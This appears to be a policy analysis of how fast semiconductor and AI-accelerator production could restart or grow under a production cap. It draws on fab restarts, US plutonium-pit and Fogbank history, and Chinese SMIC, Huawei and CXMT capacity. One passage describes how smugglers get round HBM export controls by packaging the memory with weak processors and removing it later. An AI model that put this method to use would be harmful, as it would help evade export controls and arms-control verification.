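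The pace of Renesas' recovery depended on replacing the machines destroyed in the fire, 23 in all according to Verdict. Renesas restarted on 17 April at just under 10 percent of normal capacity and aimed for 100 percent by the end of May, according to Evertiq's *Renesas' Naka fab to return to 100% by the end of May*. By then it had reached only 88 percent. The last replacement, a machine that polishes wafers flat, had arrived on 27 May and still needed weeks of setup (Renesas, 2021). Renesas' *UPDATE 10* (2021) dates the return to full production to 24 June. Renesas got all its replacements within ten weeks of the fire, whereas buyers of packaging tools in 2026 were waiting seven to nine months or more.

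The contamination in Japan reduced output by more than the length of the closure would suggest. The plants closed for two weeks, about 15 percent of a quarter (Armstrong, 2022), but Western Digital lost about seven exabytes of flash memory, or 29 percent of one quarter's output, according to Blocks and Files' *Chemical contamination at Kioxia, Western Digital NAND fabs cleaned up* (2022). The contamination had ruined wafers already in production, and Western Digital (2022) expected the plants to still be returning to full output between March and June.

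These plants all had favourable conditions for a restart. The companies still had their staff, their suppliers were still in business, and customers were waiting for chips. None of the plants used EUV machines, which are harder to maintain than older lithography tools.

Memory makers have also cut output on purpose. Micron and SK Hynix did so after prices collapsed in late 2022, and Samsung followed in April 2023. By the middle of that year, Micron was starting almost 30 percent fewer wafers. The makers reversed the cuts as prices recovered, and Kioxia's flash plants were reportedly back at full capacity by June 2024, about 20 months after it had slowed them. The lines never stopped, so that delay reflects weak demand rather than a technical limit. Nvidia's restart of the H200 in 2026 is weak evidence of restart speed for the same reason.

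### Intel's empty plant in Arizona

Intel began building Fab 42 in Chandler, Arizona, in 2011 and finished the building in late 2013, according to the City of Chandler's *Semiconductor Industry Investment Timeline in Chandler*. Sales were slow, so Intel didn't open it. The building had heating and air conditioning but no chipmaking tools when Intel mothballed it in January 2014, as bit-tech's *Intel announces plan to bring Arizona's Fab 42 online* reports.

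In early 2017 Intel announced that it would spend $7 billion to equip the plant, which became fully operational in 2020. Although the building was ready, this took between three and four years, which is near the top of the 19 to 48 months estimated above for a state with a finished building and no tools. Intel could probably have gone faster in an emergency, since the 10 nm process the plant ended up using was running years late.

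Fab 42 also shows how hard it is to prepare a building for future technology. Tom's Hardware reports that Intel designed it for 14 nm chips and made it compatible with tools for 450 mm wafers because it thought the industry might move to larger wafers. The industry stayed with 300 mm. By 2017 Intel was planning to make 7 nm chips there, but it opened the plant with 10 nm. A state that kept an empty building for ten years would also risk having designed it for the wrong technology, though Intel did manage to adapt Fab 42.

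### Plutonium pits after Rocky Flats

The longest relevant stoppage is in the production of plutonium pits, the cores that start the explosion in thermonuclear weapons. The United States could once make over a thousand pits a year at the Rocky Flats Plant in Colorado, and has been trying to recover a small part of that capacity since 1996. Most of the dates below come from *NNSA Does Not Have a Comprehensive Schedule or Cost Estimate* (2023), a report by GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress. NNSA is the agency responsible for making American nuclear weapons.

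| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1989 | Rocky Flats stops making pits after an FBI raid over safety and environmental violations |
| 1996 | The Department of Energy decides to make small numbers at Los Alamos |
| 2007 | Los Alamos completes its first pits for the stockpile and can make up to 10 a year |
| 2012 | Los Alamos stops, having made as many as the military needed |
| 2013–2016 | Safety concerns halt production work in its plutonium building for two and a half years |
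| 2018 | NNSA proposes making 80 a year at two sites by 2030 |
| October 2024 | Los Alamos completes the first pit of the new programme |
| September 2035 | The second site, at Savannah River in South Carolina, is due to be complete |

The first usable pits came 11 years after the 1996 decision, and the production rate was then about 1 percent of what Rocky Flats could make. The Energy Communities Alliance gives the date of the 2024 pit, and *NNSA Charts Buildup as Delays Mount* (Liang, 2026) gives the 2035 date. Costs have also risen. In 2023, GAO identified at least $18 billion to $24 billion in potential costs for the whole 80-pit capability. In October 2026, NNSA set a baseline of $23.5 billion for the main building at Savannah River alone (ExchangeMonitor, *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building*, 2026).

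Much of this delay came from a lack of urgency. The government waited seven years before deciding to resume production. NNSA then proposed a large pit factory in 2002 and another plutonium centre in 2006, but Congress declined to pay for either. In 2014 NNSA cancelled a laboratory building that had cost at least $350 million to design. Between 2005 and 2020 it received an average of only $226 million a year for pit-related work. The old pits were also lasting well. *The US government's dangerous rush to produce new plutonium pits* (Spaulding and Asplund, 2026) cites a 2006 finding by JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, that most pits should last at least 100 years. Those in the stockpile are now 37 to 48 years old.

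Safety rules also caused some of the delay. Plutonium can catch fire in air, and too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction. In 2011 workers at Los Alamos mishandled plutonium rods for a photograph, and some of the laboratory's criticality safety officers resigned. Spaulding and Asplund link the incident to the later shutdown. Chip plants use dangerous gases and solvents, but nothing as hazardous as plutonium, and a government in a hurry could waive some safety rules.

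The effect of lost knowledge is harder to measure, because no source separates the years lost to relearning from those lost to the other causes. Rocky Flats documented its work in detail, but after the plant closed, its records went into a vault and were nearly forgotten, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory. The laboratory now uses them to make better decisions about new pits.

NNSA hasn't quickly made up the lost time, even though the work later became urgent. In March 2022 the head of US Strategic Command told Congress that no amount of money would get NNSA to 80 pits a year by 2030. One problem was that Los Alamos had trouble buying the sealed gloveboxes in which technicians handle plutonium.

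In a February 2026 memo, a senior NNSA official told Los Alamos to reach 60 pits a year by the end of 2028, twice its previous target. If the laboratory succeeds, low priority will look like the main cause of the earlier delays. Spaulding and Asplund argue that the rush is compromising safety for no good reason.

### Fogbank

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in the W76, a warhead for submarine-launched missiles. The United States made Fogbank in the 1980s. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) decided to make more so that it could refurbish the warheads, but found that it no longer knew how.

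GAO's *NNSA and DOD Need to More Effectively Manage the Stockpile Life Extension* (2009) explains what had gone wrong. NNSA had kept few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left. The agency had dismantled the production plant at Y-12, a weapons site in Tennessee, apart from a small pilot line. NNSA knew the risk and planned to open a new plant in March 2005, then spend two years learning to make the material before the first refurbished warhead was due in September 2007.

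The plant opened about a year late. The schedule was unrealistic, and Y-12 hadn't built a new manufacturing facility in 30 years. NNSA and its contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied. NNSA imposed stricter ones late in the project, so the contractor had to install equipment that could withstand earthquakes and severe weather.

NNSA made the problems worse by giving the work low priority. It had planned to practise on the pilot line while the new plant was being built, but it moved the money to other weapons after 2003. It resumed some work in 2004, but less than it had planned. It also dropped the idea of an easier substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. An earlier NNSA review had warned against this kind of confidence.

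In March 2007, NNSA found problems with the final batches of the new Fogbank, which turned out to be caused by the material being too pure. A 2009 Los Alamos article, described in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, reported that an impurity in the original material had been essential. The new process removed this impurity, which the old one had left in, so NNSA had to change the process to put it back.

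NNSA has been making Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2009). The first refurbished warhead was a year late, and the problems cost $69 million: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the assembly plant in Texas on standby.

These dates suggest that missing know-how delayed production by roughly two years, the time between the plant's opening around March 2006 and its making good material. NNSA had originally expected the learning to take about that long. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* more sceptically says that Fogbank production only needed "some emphasis". A lack of emphasis may explain the late start, but an urgent effort by several laboratories and plants in 2007 still failed to fix the material by the September deadline.

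More recently, in November 2026, NNSA approved Y-12 to make "binary" alloy, a material for the cases inside nuclear weapons, for the first time in 20 years. Until then, the country had relied on a limited stock of old material, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. Restores Key Nuclear Weapons Manufacturing Capability After 20 Years* (2026). The department doesn't say when work on the restart began, so its account doesn't show how long the restart took.

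A government attempting a breakout would act urgently and could relax safety rules, so most of the 35 years between Rocky Flats and the 2024 pit don't apply to chips, though the two years of relearning probably do. Even with experienced engineers and working lines, Samsung took 18 or 19 months to get its twelve-layer HBM past Nvidia's tests.

### What decays in an idle chip plant

Little evidence exists on how a leading-edge plant would age if it stood idle for years. The best description of a restart comes from NXP, whose two Austin plants lost power, gas and water during a freeze on 15 February 2021. NXP normally takes about a week to shut a plant down safely for scheduled maintenance and two more to restart it, but in the freeze it had to stop everything within hours. Utilities came back in late February, and initial production had resumed by mid-March, while safety checks continued.

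The building's pipes and air systems can also fail. NXP's cleanrooms, which normally stay within one degree of their target temperature, got so cold that copper pipes burst. Workers had to cut out damaged air handlers and lower 1,000-pound replacements through the roof with a crane. A plant in a mild climate, with its pipes drained in advance, would avoid this damage. But over several years, damp could still corrode its gas lines and bacteria could grow in its water system, and engineers would have to clean or replace both.

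Chipmaking tools lose their calibration when they are shut down. To restart its plants, NXP had to check just under 1,000 tools in each one. Powering them up took many days, and proving that they were ready for production took several more. Engineers checked every tool for specks a thousandth of the width of a hair. Leading-edge tools are more sensitive than NXP's. After years without power, vacuum pumps could seize and seals could harden. An EUV machine would probably be among the hardest to revive because of its mirrors and powerful light source.

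Spare parts and service would become harder to get the longer plants stayed closed. ASML and other toolmakers keep engineers near their customers' plants, and they make parts because customers keep buying them. If most leading-edge plants closed, these firms would move their engineers to other work and stop making some parts. Repairs that now take a few days could take months. A state could stockpile common parts, but it would struggle to predict every failure.

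Chemicals spoil faster but are easier to replace. Photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, typically lasts only months, so a restarted plant would need fresh supplies. A stopped plant must also keep some systems running and some staff on site while it has large tanks of gases and chemicals. During the freeze, about 20 people stayed at each of NXP's plants around the clock to keep it safe.

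A saved recipe may not be enough to restart a chip production line. A chipmaker can store every temperature, pressure and gas flow on a computer, which is far more than NNSA had for Fogbank. But engineers also make small adjustments for individual machines, and those adjustments may no longer work once the machines have aged or a supplier has changed a chemical. The recipe may also leave out something essential that its writers didn't know about, as happened with the impurity in Fogbank.

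The greatest loss in a long stoppage would probably be engineers, as some retired and others moved to other industries. A government could rehire some of them, but those away for ten years would have forgotten a lot and would have to learn newer tools.

### Warm, cold and dismantled plants

Restart times depend on how completely a plant has closed. A warm plant keeps its air clean and its tools powered and maintained, and a core of experienced staff runs occasional test wafers. A cold plant still has its tools, but everything is switched off. A dismantled plant has lost its tools and perhaps its building.

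All the ranges in this table are inferences. They assume that the state can hire experienced engineers and that toolmakers are still in business.

| State of the plant | Months to volume production | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | 4–9 | Up to 2 months to requalify tools, up to 3 to raise output, and 3–4 for wafers to pass through the plant |
| Cold | 7–24 | The time from first tools to volume production at TSMC's new plants |
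| Dismantled, building kept | 19–48 | A wait of 12–24 months for tools, then 7–24 months as above |
| Dismantled, building demolished | 27–51 | The estimate for a new plant |

The range for a cold plant is the least certain. Its tools are already in place, which should save time compared with a new plant, but many will need repairs. The lower end is plausible if the owners shut the plant down carefully and it stood idle for only a year or two. After ten years, the upper end is more likely. If the EUV machines were beyond repair, the plant would have little advantage over an empty building.

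Missing engineers could add up to two years if relearning took as long as it did for Fogbank. A cold plant would then need as much as four years to restart, which is also the upper estimate for a plant with good engineers and no tools. An agreement that destroyed equipment but let a state's engineers keep practicing their skills might therefore delay a restart less than one that left the equipment idle for a decade.

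The difference between warm and cold plants matters most in the first two years of a breakout. For example, a plant might process 50,000 wafers a month, with each wafer providing logic for six accelerators. At the midpoint of each range, it could supply logic for about 5 million accelerators in 24 months if warm, about 2.5 million if cold, and none if dismantled. Building that many accelerators would also require enough HBM and packaging.

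### Why packaging lines may restart sooner

CoWoS packaging doesn't need EUV machines, and its features are much coarser than those of a leading-edge logic die. The wiring on an interposer is measured in micrometres, so a particle that would ruin a transistor may do no harm. Packaging, assembly and testing take about eight weeks, compared with three to four months for a logic wafer, so engineers can see the results of a change sooner and correct mistakes faster.

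Two to eight months seems reasonable for a stopped line that is still intact to produce its first output, if experienced staff are available. This is an inference from TSMC's plan to start small-scale production at its AP8 plant about eight months after the first machines arrived. Eight months is a rough upper limit because an intact line already has its machines in place. Reaching full output would take longer.

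Poor yields would waste logic dies and HBM, though. If half the packages failed after a restart, each working accelerator would use up two sets. A state short of HBM might have to run a packaging line slowly until its yield improved, or practise first with dummy chips.

### Keeping skills alive under a cap

Engineers would keep most of their logic-chip skills by making phone chips, because the plants would stay in full production, which preserves skills better than warm standby. They would lose only some practice with very large dies.

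Making ordinary DRAM would likewise keep engineers in practice at making HBM's memory cells, but not at making vias or stacking thin dies. Some of those skills would survive elsewhere. Makers of camera sensors also thin wafers, bond them together and connect the layers, and TSMC packages phone processors with InFO, a simpler relative of CoWoS. People who do this work would still have to learn the details of HBM and CoWoS.

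A cap that allowed a few thousand accelerators a year would preserve more. Making 5,000 working Rubins a year would take about 400 CoWoS wafers, or roughly one a day, and about 2,000 HBM wafers. That would keep a small team in practice and show that the recipes still work, but it wouldn't sustain thousands of operators or a healthy group of toolmakers. A state would have to rebuild both before it could produce accelerators in volume.

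Los Alamos had a similar small capacity and then let it lapse. After replacing the pits in 31 warheads, it didn't complete another for the stockpile for over a decade. Spaulding and Asplund suggest that the laboratory was not committed enough to maintaining its existing capability. A government could avoid this by paying people to stay ready even when they had nothing to make. NNSA did so during the Fogbank delay, when much of the $24 million standby cost went to keeping the assembly plant ready and its technicians in practice.

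Proposals to dismantle plants would have to deal with the engineering teams as well as the machines. Inspectors can count EUV machines and packaging tools, but a cap on accelerator production would not cover a few hundred engineers practising on dummy chips, because they would make no accelerators.

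## Making accelerators in China with older processes

Export controls stop Chinese chipmakers from buying EUV machines, but Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million of its Ascend accelerators in 2026, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Epoch AI cites. SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, prints logic dies for these accelerators with older lithography machines. If a state can make useful accelerators this way, a production cap that covers only EUV machines and leading-edge plants would miss them.

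### Printing fine lines with older machines

SMIC's machines use deep-ultraviolet (DUV) light, which has a wavelength of 193 nm, compared with 13.5 nm for EUV. The wavelength limits how fine a pattern one exposure can print:

smallest half-pitch = k₁ × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next. The numerical aperture describes how wide a cone of light the lens can use, and is 1.35 on the best DUV machines. The factor k₁ depends on how well engineers control the process, but it can't fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. The smallest possible half-pitch is therefore about 36 nm, which means lines 71 nm apart, though in practice chipmakers stay closer to 80 nm. The wires on a 7 nm-class chip are only about 40 nm apart ("7 nm" is the name of a generation, not a measurement), and some parts of its transistors are closer still.

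Chipmakers get finer patterns by working on the same layer several times. The simplest method splits the pattern between two masks. The plant prints and etches half the lines, then prints the other half in the gaps, and the two halves have to line up to within a few nanometres. Another method, self-aligned double patterning, needs less precise alignment. The plant prints widely spaced lines, coats their sides with a thin film and removes the original lines. Each line leaves behind two thin walls, which guide the etching of twice as many lines. Repeating the process gives four lines for each original one. Extra masks then cut the lines wherever the circuit needs a gap.

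Each repeated patterning step adds deposition, etching, cleaning and measurement. By rough industry counts, a chip takes about 45 masks at 28 nm, 60 at 14 nm and 85 at 7 nm without EUV. A 5 nm chip without EUV would take more than 110. If the steps for each mask left 99.5 percent of dies undamaged, 74 percent of dies would survive 60 masks, but only 58 percent would survive 110.

The extra steps also take time. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with about three months for similar TSMC processes. The TSMC figure probably leaves out packaging, since a complete run at TSMC takes over five months even with HBM in stock. SMIC may therefore take about one and a half times as long as TSMC, rather than almost three times as long.

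Repeated exposures explain only part of SMIC's low yields, because TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV in 2018 and got good yields. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) also blame export controls, an immature process and the size of the Ascend dies in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study. They point out that ASML's NXT:1980, a DUV machine that Chinese plants can still buy, can make 7 nm-class chips and could probably make more advanced ones if a government ignored the cost.

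Epoch AI doesn't expect SMIC to get past the equivalent of 5 nm before the end of the decade. SMIC's best process in mass production, N+3, fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for Rubin. Its successor, N+4, should increase that density by about 20 percent and will probably be used in Ascend chips starting in 2028.

### SMIC's yields and capacity

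SMIC doesn't publish yields for its 7 nm-class lines. Epoch AI gives an example in which 70 percent of Huawei's 137 mm² phone chips work. Under the random-defect formula used for TSMC's dies, that yield implies about 0.26 fatal defects per square centimetre, four times TSMC's rate. The table applies this defect rate to Huawei's main accelerators, the Ascend 910C in 2025 and the Ascend 950 in 2026, which each have two logic dies.

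| Accelerator | Area of each die | Dies per wafer | Die yield | Pairs of working dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910C, if SMIC makes it | 665 mm² | 76 | 18% | 7 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 mm² | 137 | 35% | 24 |
| Nvidia Blackwell, made by TSMC | 800 mm² | 62 | 60% | 18 |

The smaller die lets Huawei get more than three times as many accelerators from a wafer, which is probably why Huawei chose it. But each 950 has half the computing power of an H100, so a wafer of them provides about 12 H100-equivalents before packaging, compared with about 46 for a wafer of Blackwells.

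The real yields could be higher or lower. Tom's Hardware reports that only about one in five of the dies that SMIC makes for Cambricon, another Chinese chip designer, meets its target. Analysts' projections often assume that a little under half of Ascend dies will.

Estimates of SMIC's capacity differ even more. Patel and colleagues put it at 45,000 wafers a month for 7 nm and below at the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. But TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a *Nikkei* report that all of China was making fewer than 20,000 such wafers, presumably per month. Unused capacity probably doesn't explain the gap between this output figure and Patel and colleagues' capacity figures, because SMIC as a whole ran at 93.7 percent of capacity in the second quarter of 2026 (James,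 *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, 2026).

China plans to expand quickly. *Nikkei*'s sources gave a target of 100,000 wafers within one or two years, and some spoke of another 500,000 by 2030. Huawei is adding two dedicated plants. Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, can reportedly make 7 nm-class chips too. Heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* mentions several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. SMIC is also working on a 5 nm process. A thinly sourced forecast, from a press report reposted on the chip industry forum SemiWiki, put its yield at about 30 percent and its cost at 50 percent above that of TSMC's process.

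SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, but this is weak evidence of how many accelerators it makes. Its co-chief executive credited faster growth in AI-related demand for power chips, specialty memory and controllers (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*).

### How many Ascends Huawei has made

US officials said that Huawei would make about 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, while outside analysts estimated 700,000 or more. The table shows the main estimates.

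| Year | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 507,000 accelerators | All models, mostly the older 910B |
| 2025 | About 200,000 accelerators | US officials' figure |
| 2025 | About 300,000 accelerators | The 910C only |
| 2025 | 800,000–805,000 accelerators | All models, including those with TSMC dies |
| 2026 | Up to 1.6 million dies | Huawei's plan in 2025, including dies in stock |
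| 2026 | 1.5 million accelerators | All models, half of them without HBM |

The estimates for 2025 differ mainly because of dies that Huawei got from TSMC through intermediaries, in violation of export controls. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million of these dies, so Huawei could have made all 1.3 million accelerators that they estimate for 2024 and 2025 without dies from SMIC. A 910B has one die and a 910C has two, so those accelerators needed about 2 million dies, or 2.5 million if a fifth of the packages failed.

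The official figure may therefore have been a reasonable estimate of what China could make by itself, but far too low for what Huawei could deliver. Patel and colleagues think it was wrong even for SMIC, which they believe needed only a small share of its capacity to make more than a million dies.

Confusing dies with accelerators would also overstate Huawei's planned output for 2026. RCR Wireless' *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips* relays a Bloomberg report that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs that year, twice as many as in 2025, and up to 1.6 million dies in total. The 910Cs would use two dies each, leaving at most 400,000 for other accelerators, so the plan allowed for at most a million accelerators. The plan also included dies that Huawei already had, according to Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*.

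Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million accelerators would take 3 million dies. It adds up what each source of memory could support:

| Model | Memory | Accelerators in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower, non-HBM memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together these come to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4 percent of the 23 million that Epoch expects Nvidia to make. The total implies that a 910C counts as about 0.8 of an H100. If a 910B counts half as much, Huawei's output was roughly 200,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 and nearly 600,000 in 2025.

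### Stockpiled, smuggled and Chinese memory

Foreign memory made most of this growth possible. Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million HBM stacks before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Patel and colleagues trace 11.4 million of them directly to Samsung. Each 910C uses eight stacks, so the stockpile was enough for 1.6 million chips. Epoch AI expects it to run out in 2026.

Smuggling replaces some of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that export controls keep out of China. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) summarizes an investigation by The Information that describes one method. American rules ban exports of HBM by itself, but whether a finished package can be exported depends on its processor. Smugglers therefore have packaging firms attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak to be useful, then ship the packages to Hong Kong. Couriers carry them into mainland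 China, where workshops melt the solder and remove the memory. Many stacks crack or warp along the way. The same method could evade a production cap that classified packages only by their processors.

A Shenzhen broker told The Information that an HBM3E unit now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. At that price, the four stacks in an Ascend 950DT would cost about $16,000. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese chipmakers raise prices as memory shortage hits* (2026), Huawei has raised the price of the 950DT by 20 to 50 percent in two months, to more than $37,000. It has also asked some customers to find their own memory.

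CXMT, China's largest DRAM maker, is trying to fill the gap. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected it to make about two million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. It has had trouble with newer generations of HBM. TrendForce's *HBM Market Bulletin* (2026) reports that technical barriers were delaying its HBM3 in January. Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) reports that CXMT planned to begin limited HBM3E production by the end of the year, although only 20 to 30 percent of its chips worked. SK Hynix's yield is about 70 percent, so CXMT needs almost three times as many wafers for the same output. In tests, CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's previous generation.

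Equipment controls slow CXMT but don't stop it. The United States restricts the tools that fill through-silicon vias, and one of the two main suppliers of the tools that etch them. It barely restricts wafer grinders, and most of the machines that align and bond the layers of an HBM stack are outside the controls, according to Epoch AI. CXMT also stockpiled years' worth of tools in 2024. Three Chinese firms are developing their own machines for assembling HBM stacks, Tom's Hardware reports.

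SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT will raise its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026 and 100,000 at the end of 2028. China's memory shortage could therefore ease within a few years, even if its yields stay poor.

### Memory or logic

HBM is probably the scarcest part of the Chinese supply chain now. Its price is high, and Huawei designed the 950PR to work without it. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025, Chinese officials asked the United States to relax its controls on HBM but didn't ask for access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

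Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, emphasize logic instead. Whether they are right depends on which estimate of SMIC's capacity is more accurate. At the yields in the table above, and with a fifth of packages failing, Huawei's 1.5 million accelerators for 2026 would take about 134,000 wafers if SMIC made every die. That is about a fifth of a year's output by SemiAnalysis's figures, which leaves plenty for phones and other designers. By *Nikkei*'s figures it is more than half, and Cambricon and the others would have to compete for the rest. Logic could then be nearly as scarce as memory, especially for the 950PR, which doesn't need HBM.

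### Matching 100,000 H100s with older chips

A state could also try to make accelerators on 14 or 28 nm lines, which are much more common than 7 nm ones. No current accelerator is a good guide to what these lines could produce, so the estimates below start from Nvidia's V100, launched in 2017 and made on a TSMC process close to 14 nm. The V100 had one die of about 800 mm², performed 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second and drew 300 watts. An H100 performs about 990 trillion, nearly eight times as many, and draws 700 watts.

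For 28 nm, the estimates assume a die of the same size with half the V100's computing power and two and a half times the energy use per operation. Other assumptions are:

- 600 watts for an Ascend 950
- 45 percent die yield at 14 and 28 nm, where defects are rarer than on SMIC's 7 nm lines
- 80 percent packaging yield for everything except the H100, which gets 90 percent
- as much power again for processors, networking and cooling as for the accelerators

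| Process | Accelerators | Wafers | Power | Electricity per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC 5 nm family (H100) | 100,000 | 3,000 | 140 MW | 1.2 TWh |
| SMIC 7 nm class (Ascend 950) | 198,000 | 10,000 | 240 MW | 2.1 TWh |
| 14 nm (V100 or similar) | 790,000 | 35,000 | 470 MW | 4.2 TWh |
| 28 nm (half a V100) | 1.6 million | 71,000 | 1,200 MW | 10.4 TWh |

The 7 nm figure would be 18,000 wafers if SMIC's die yield on the 950 were 20 percent, and about 7,000 if it were 50 percent. A new 14 nm design without the V100's circuits for graphics and scientific work might need a third fewer wafers than the table shows.

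Wafers aren't the main obstacle at this scale. TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across all its processes, so 71,000 wafers is small for the industry as a whole. The 1,200 megawatts of power is about the output of a large nuclear reactor. China could supply that much power but would struggle to hide it.

Memory is a bigger problem, because every accelerator needs its own. With four stacks each, the Ascends would need 790,000 stacks. The 14 nm accelerators would need 3.2 million, more than Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make in 2026. Moving to 14 nm would help a state with plenty of memory and too few 7 nm wafers, but China is in roughly the opposite position. The state could use slower, ordinary memory, but it would need a new design either way.

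Substituting 28 nm chips stops making sense at large scale because they use too much power. Ten million H100-equivalents made at 28 nm would need about 120 gigawatts, or roughly a tenth of all the electricity China generates. The same computing power from Ascend 950s would need 24 gigawatts.

### Connecting many weak chips

Training a large model requires accelerators to exchange results constantly, so a cluster of weak chips needs more links to match a cluster of strong ones. Nvidia puts 72 Blackwells in a rack and connects them so that all can communicate at full speed at once. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 Ascends the same way, but needs 16 racks and optical cables.

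Its newer Atlas 950 SuperPoD connects 8,192 Ascends in layers, with 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod, and eight pods joined by another set of switches. Neighbouring chips have fast connections, but data for distant chips passes through shared links that can become congested. How well this works depends on whether software can keep most traffic local. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia on large systems, but notes that Huawei hasn't published the measurements needed to judge the SuperPoD.

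Even a full SuperPoD has only about 4,100 H100-equivalents. Reaching 100,000 would take 24 SuperPoDs containing about 3,100 racks of accelerators, while fewer than 600 racks of Blackwells would provide the same compute.

Failures also become more frequent. If each accelerator fails on average once every five years, a cluster of 40,000 Blackwells (about 100,000 H100-equivalents) would have a failure roughly every hour. With 198,000 Ascends there would be one every 13 minutes, and with 790,000 chips made at 14 nm, one about every three minutes. Each failure can interrupt a training run until engineers or software replace the chip and reload saved work.

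Huawei's experience suggests that these problems are serious but manageable for some tasks. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, tried to train its R2 model on Ascends but couldn't complete a run, even with help from Huawei's engineers. Huawei has also cut its next planned SuperPoD from 15,488 accelerators to 4,096. *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市 專家潑冷水* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 三立新聞網, reports that experts attribute the cut to shortages of production capacity and HBM rather than to networking. Huawei's rotating chairman said the company's capacity couldn't meet demand even within China.

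### Hard to police, slow to use

The Chinese supply chain could make a production cap hard to enforce. SMIC has no EUV machines, so inspectors would have to track its DUV machines, which also make chips for cars, phones and appliances. Outside estimates of Ascend output in 2025 differed by a factor of four, even though Huawei was selling the chips openly.

Even a small evasion could also produce far more accelerators than a cap of a few thousand a year would allow. One percent of the 60,000 wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expects at SMIC would be enough for about 140,000 Ascend 950s a year, or 70,000 H100-equivalents. A cap that counted only accelerators with HBM would not cover the 950PR or gaming graphics chips.

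But this supply chain depends partly on other countries. Huawei has relied on TSMC dies, Korean memory and foreign lithography machines, and Patel and colleagues believe that TSMC also makes its network switches. An agreement could restrict these goods if it included the countries that supply them, though smuggling and stockpiles have already weakened similar controls.

Whether Chinese production is too slow for a breakout depends on how much compute the breakout requires. Without stockpiled or smuggled HBM, Huawei's 2026 mix of accelerators with Chinese memory provides about 500,000 H100-equivalents a year, three-quarters of them in 950PRs, which have slow memory. Epoch estimates that Chinese HBM alone could support about a million H100-equivalents a year by 2028. Its optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12 to 18 million, assuming China makes two million DRAM wafers a month and uses 30 percent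 of them for HBM. The table includes an eight-month wait for the first chips and assumes constant output after that.

| Rate of Chinese production | 100,000 H100-equivalents | 1 million | 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Chinese memory of all kinds | 10 months | 32 months | Over 20 years |
| 2028, Chinese HBM only | 9 months | 20 months | Over 10 years |
| 2030, optimistic scenario | 8 months | 9 months | 15–18 months |

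Chinese production is already fast enough to matter for a goal of 100,000 accelerators, but it is far too slow for 10 million, even if SMIC's capacity and yields are at the high end of the estimates. That could change by 2030, mainly because of growth in HBM production. An agreement that froze Chinese HBM capacity at about 30,000 wafers a month could keep the larger goal many years away without closing any of SMIC's plants, unless Huawei found a way to do the same work with ordinary memory.

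## What was visible before the expansion

A production cap gives other governments useful warning only if they notice a surge before the new accelerators are running. The growth of 2023 to 2026 is an easy test of whether they could, because hardly anyone tried to hide it. Listed companies published their plans, and trade journalists reported on individual buildings. A sign that gave little warning then would probably give even less in a breakout.

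### Nvidia's purchase commitments

Nvidia reports each quarter how much it has committed to pay suppliers for parts and future capacity. In 2023 these commitments rose in the same quarter as data centre revenue, although they should rise well before sales because chips take months to make. Revenue jumped from $4.28 billion in the quarter to 30 April to $10.32 billion in the quarter to 30 July, and Nvidia published the new commitments figure only in late August.

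Dividing the commitments by Nvidia's cost of sales gives the number of quarters of production they would cover. The 2023 figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on First Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results* and *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2024 Results*. The April and July 2026 figures come from Nvidia's *CFO Commentary on Second Quarter Fiscal 2027 Results*, and the October figure comes from secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026).

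| Date | Supply commitments | Cost of sales that quarter | Quarters covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 April 2023 | $7.3 billion | $2.5 billion | 2.9 |
| 30 July 2023 | $11.2 billion | $4.0 billion | 2.8 |
| 26 April 2026 | $119 billion | $20.5 billion | 5.8 |
| 26 July 2026 | $279 billion | $24.1 billion | 11.6 |
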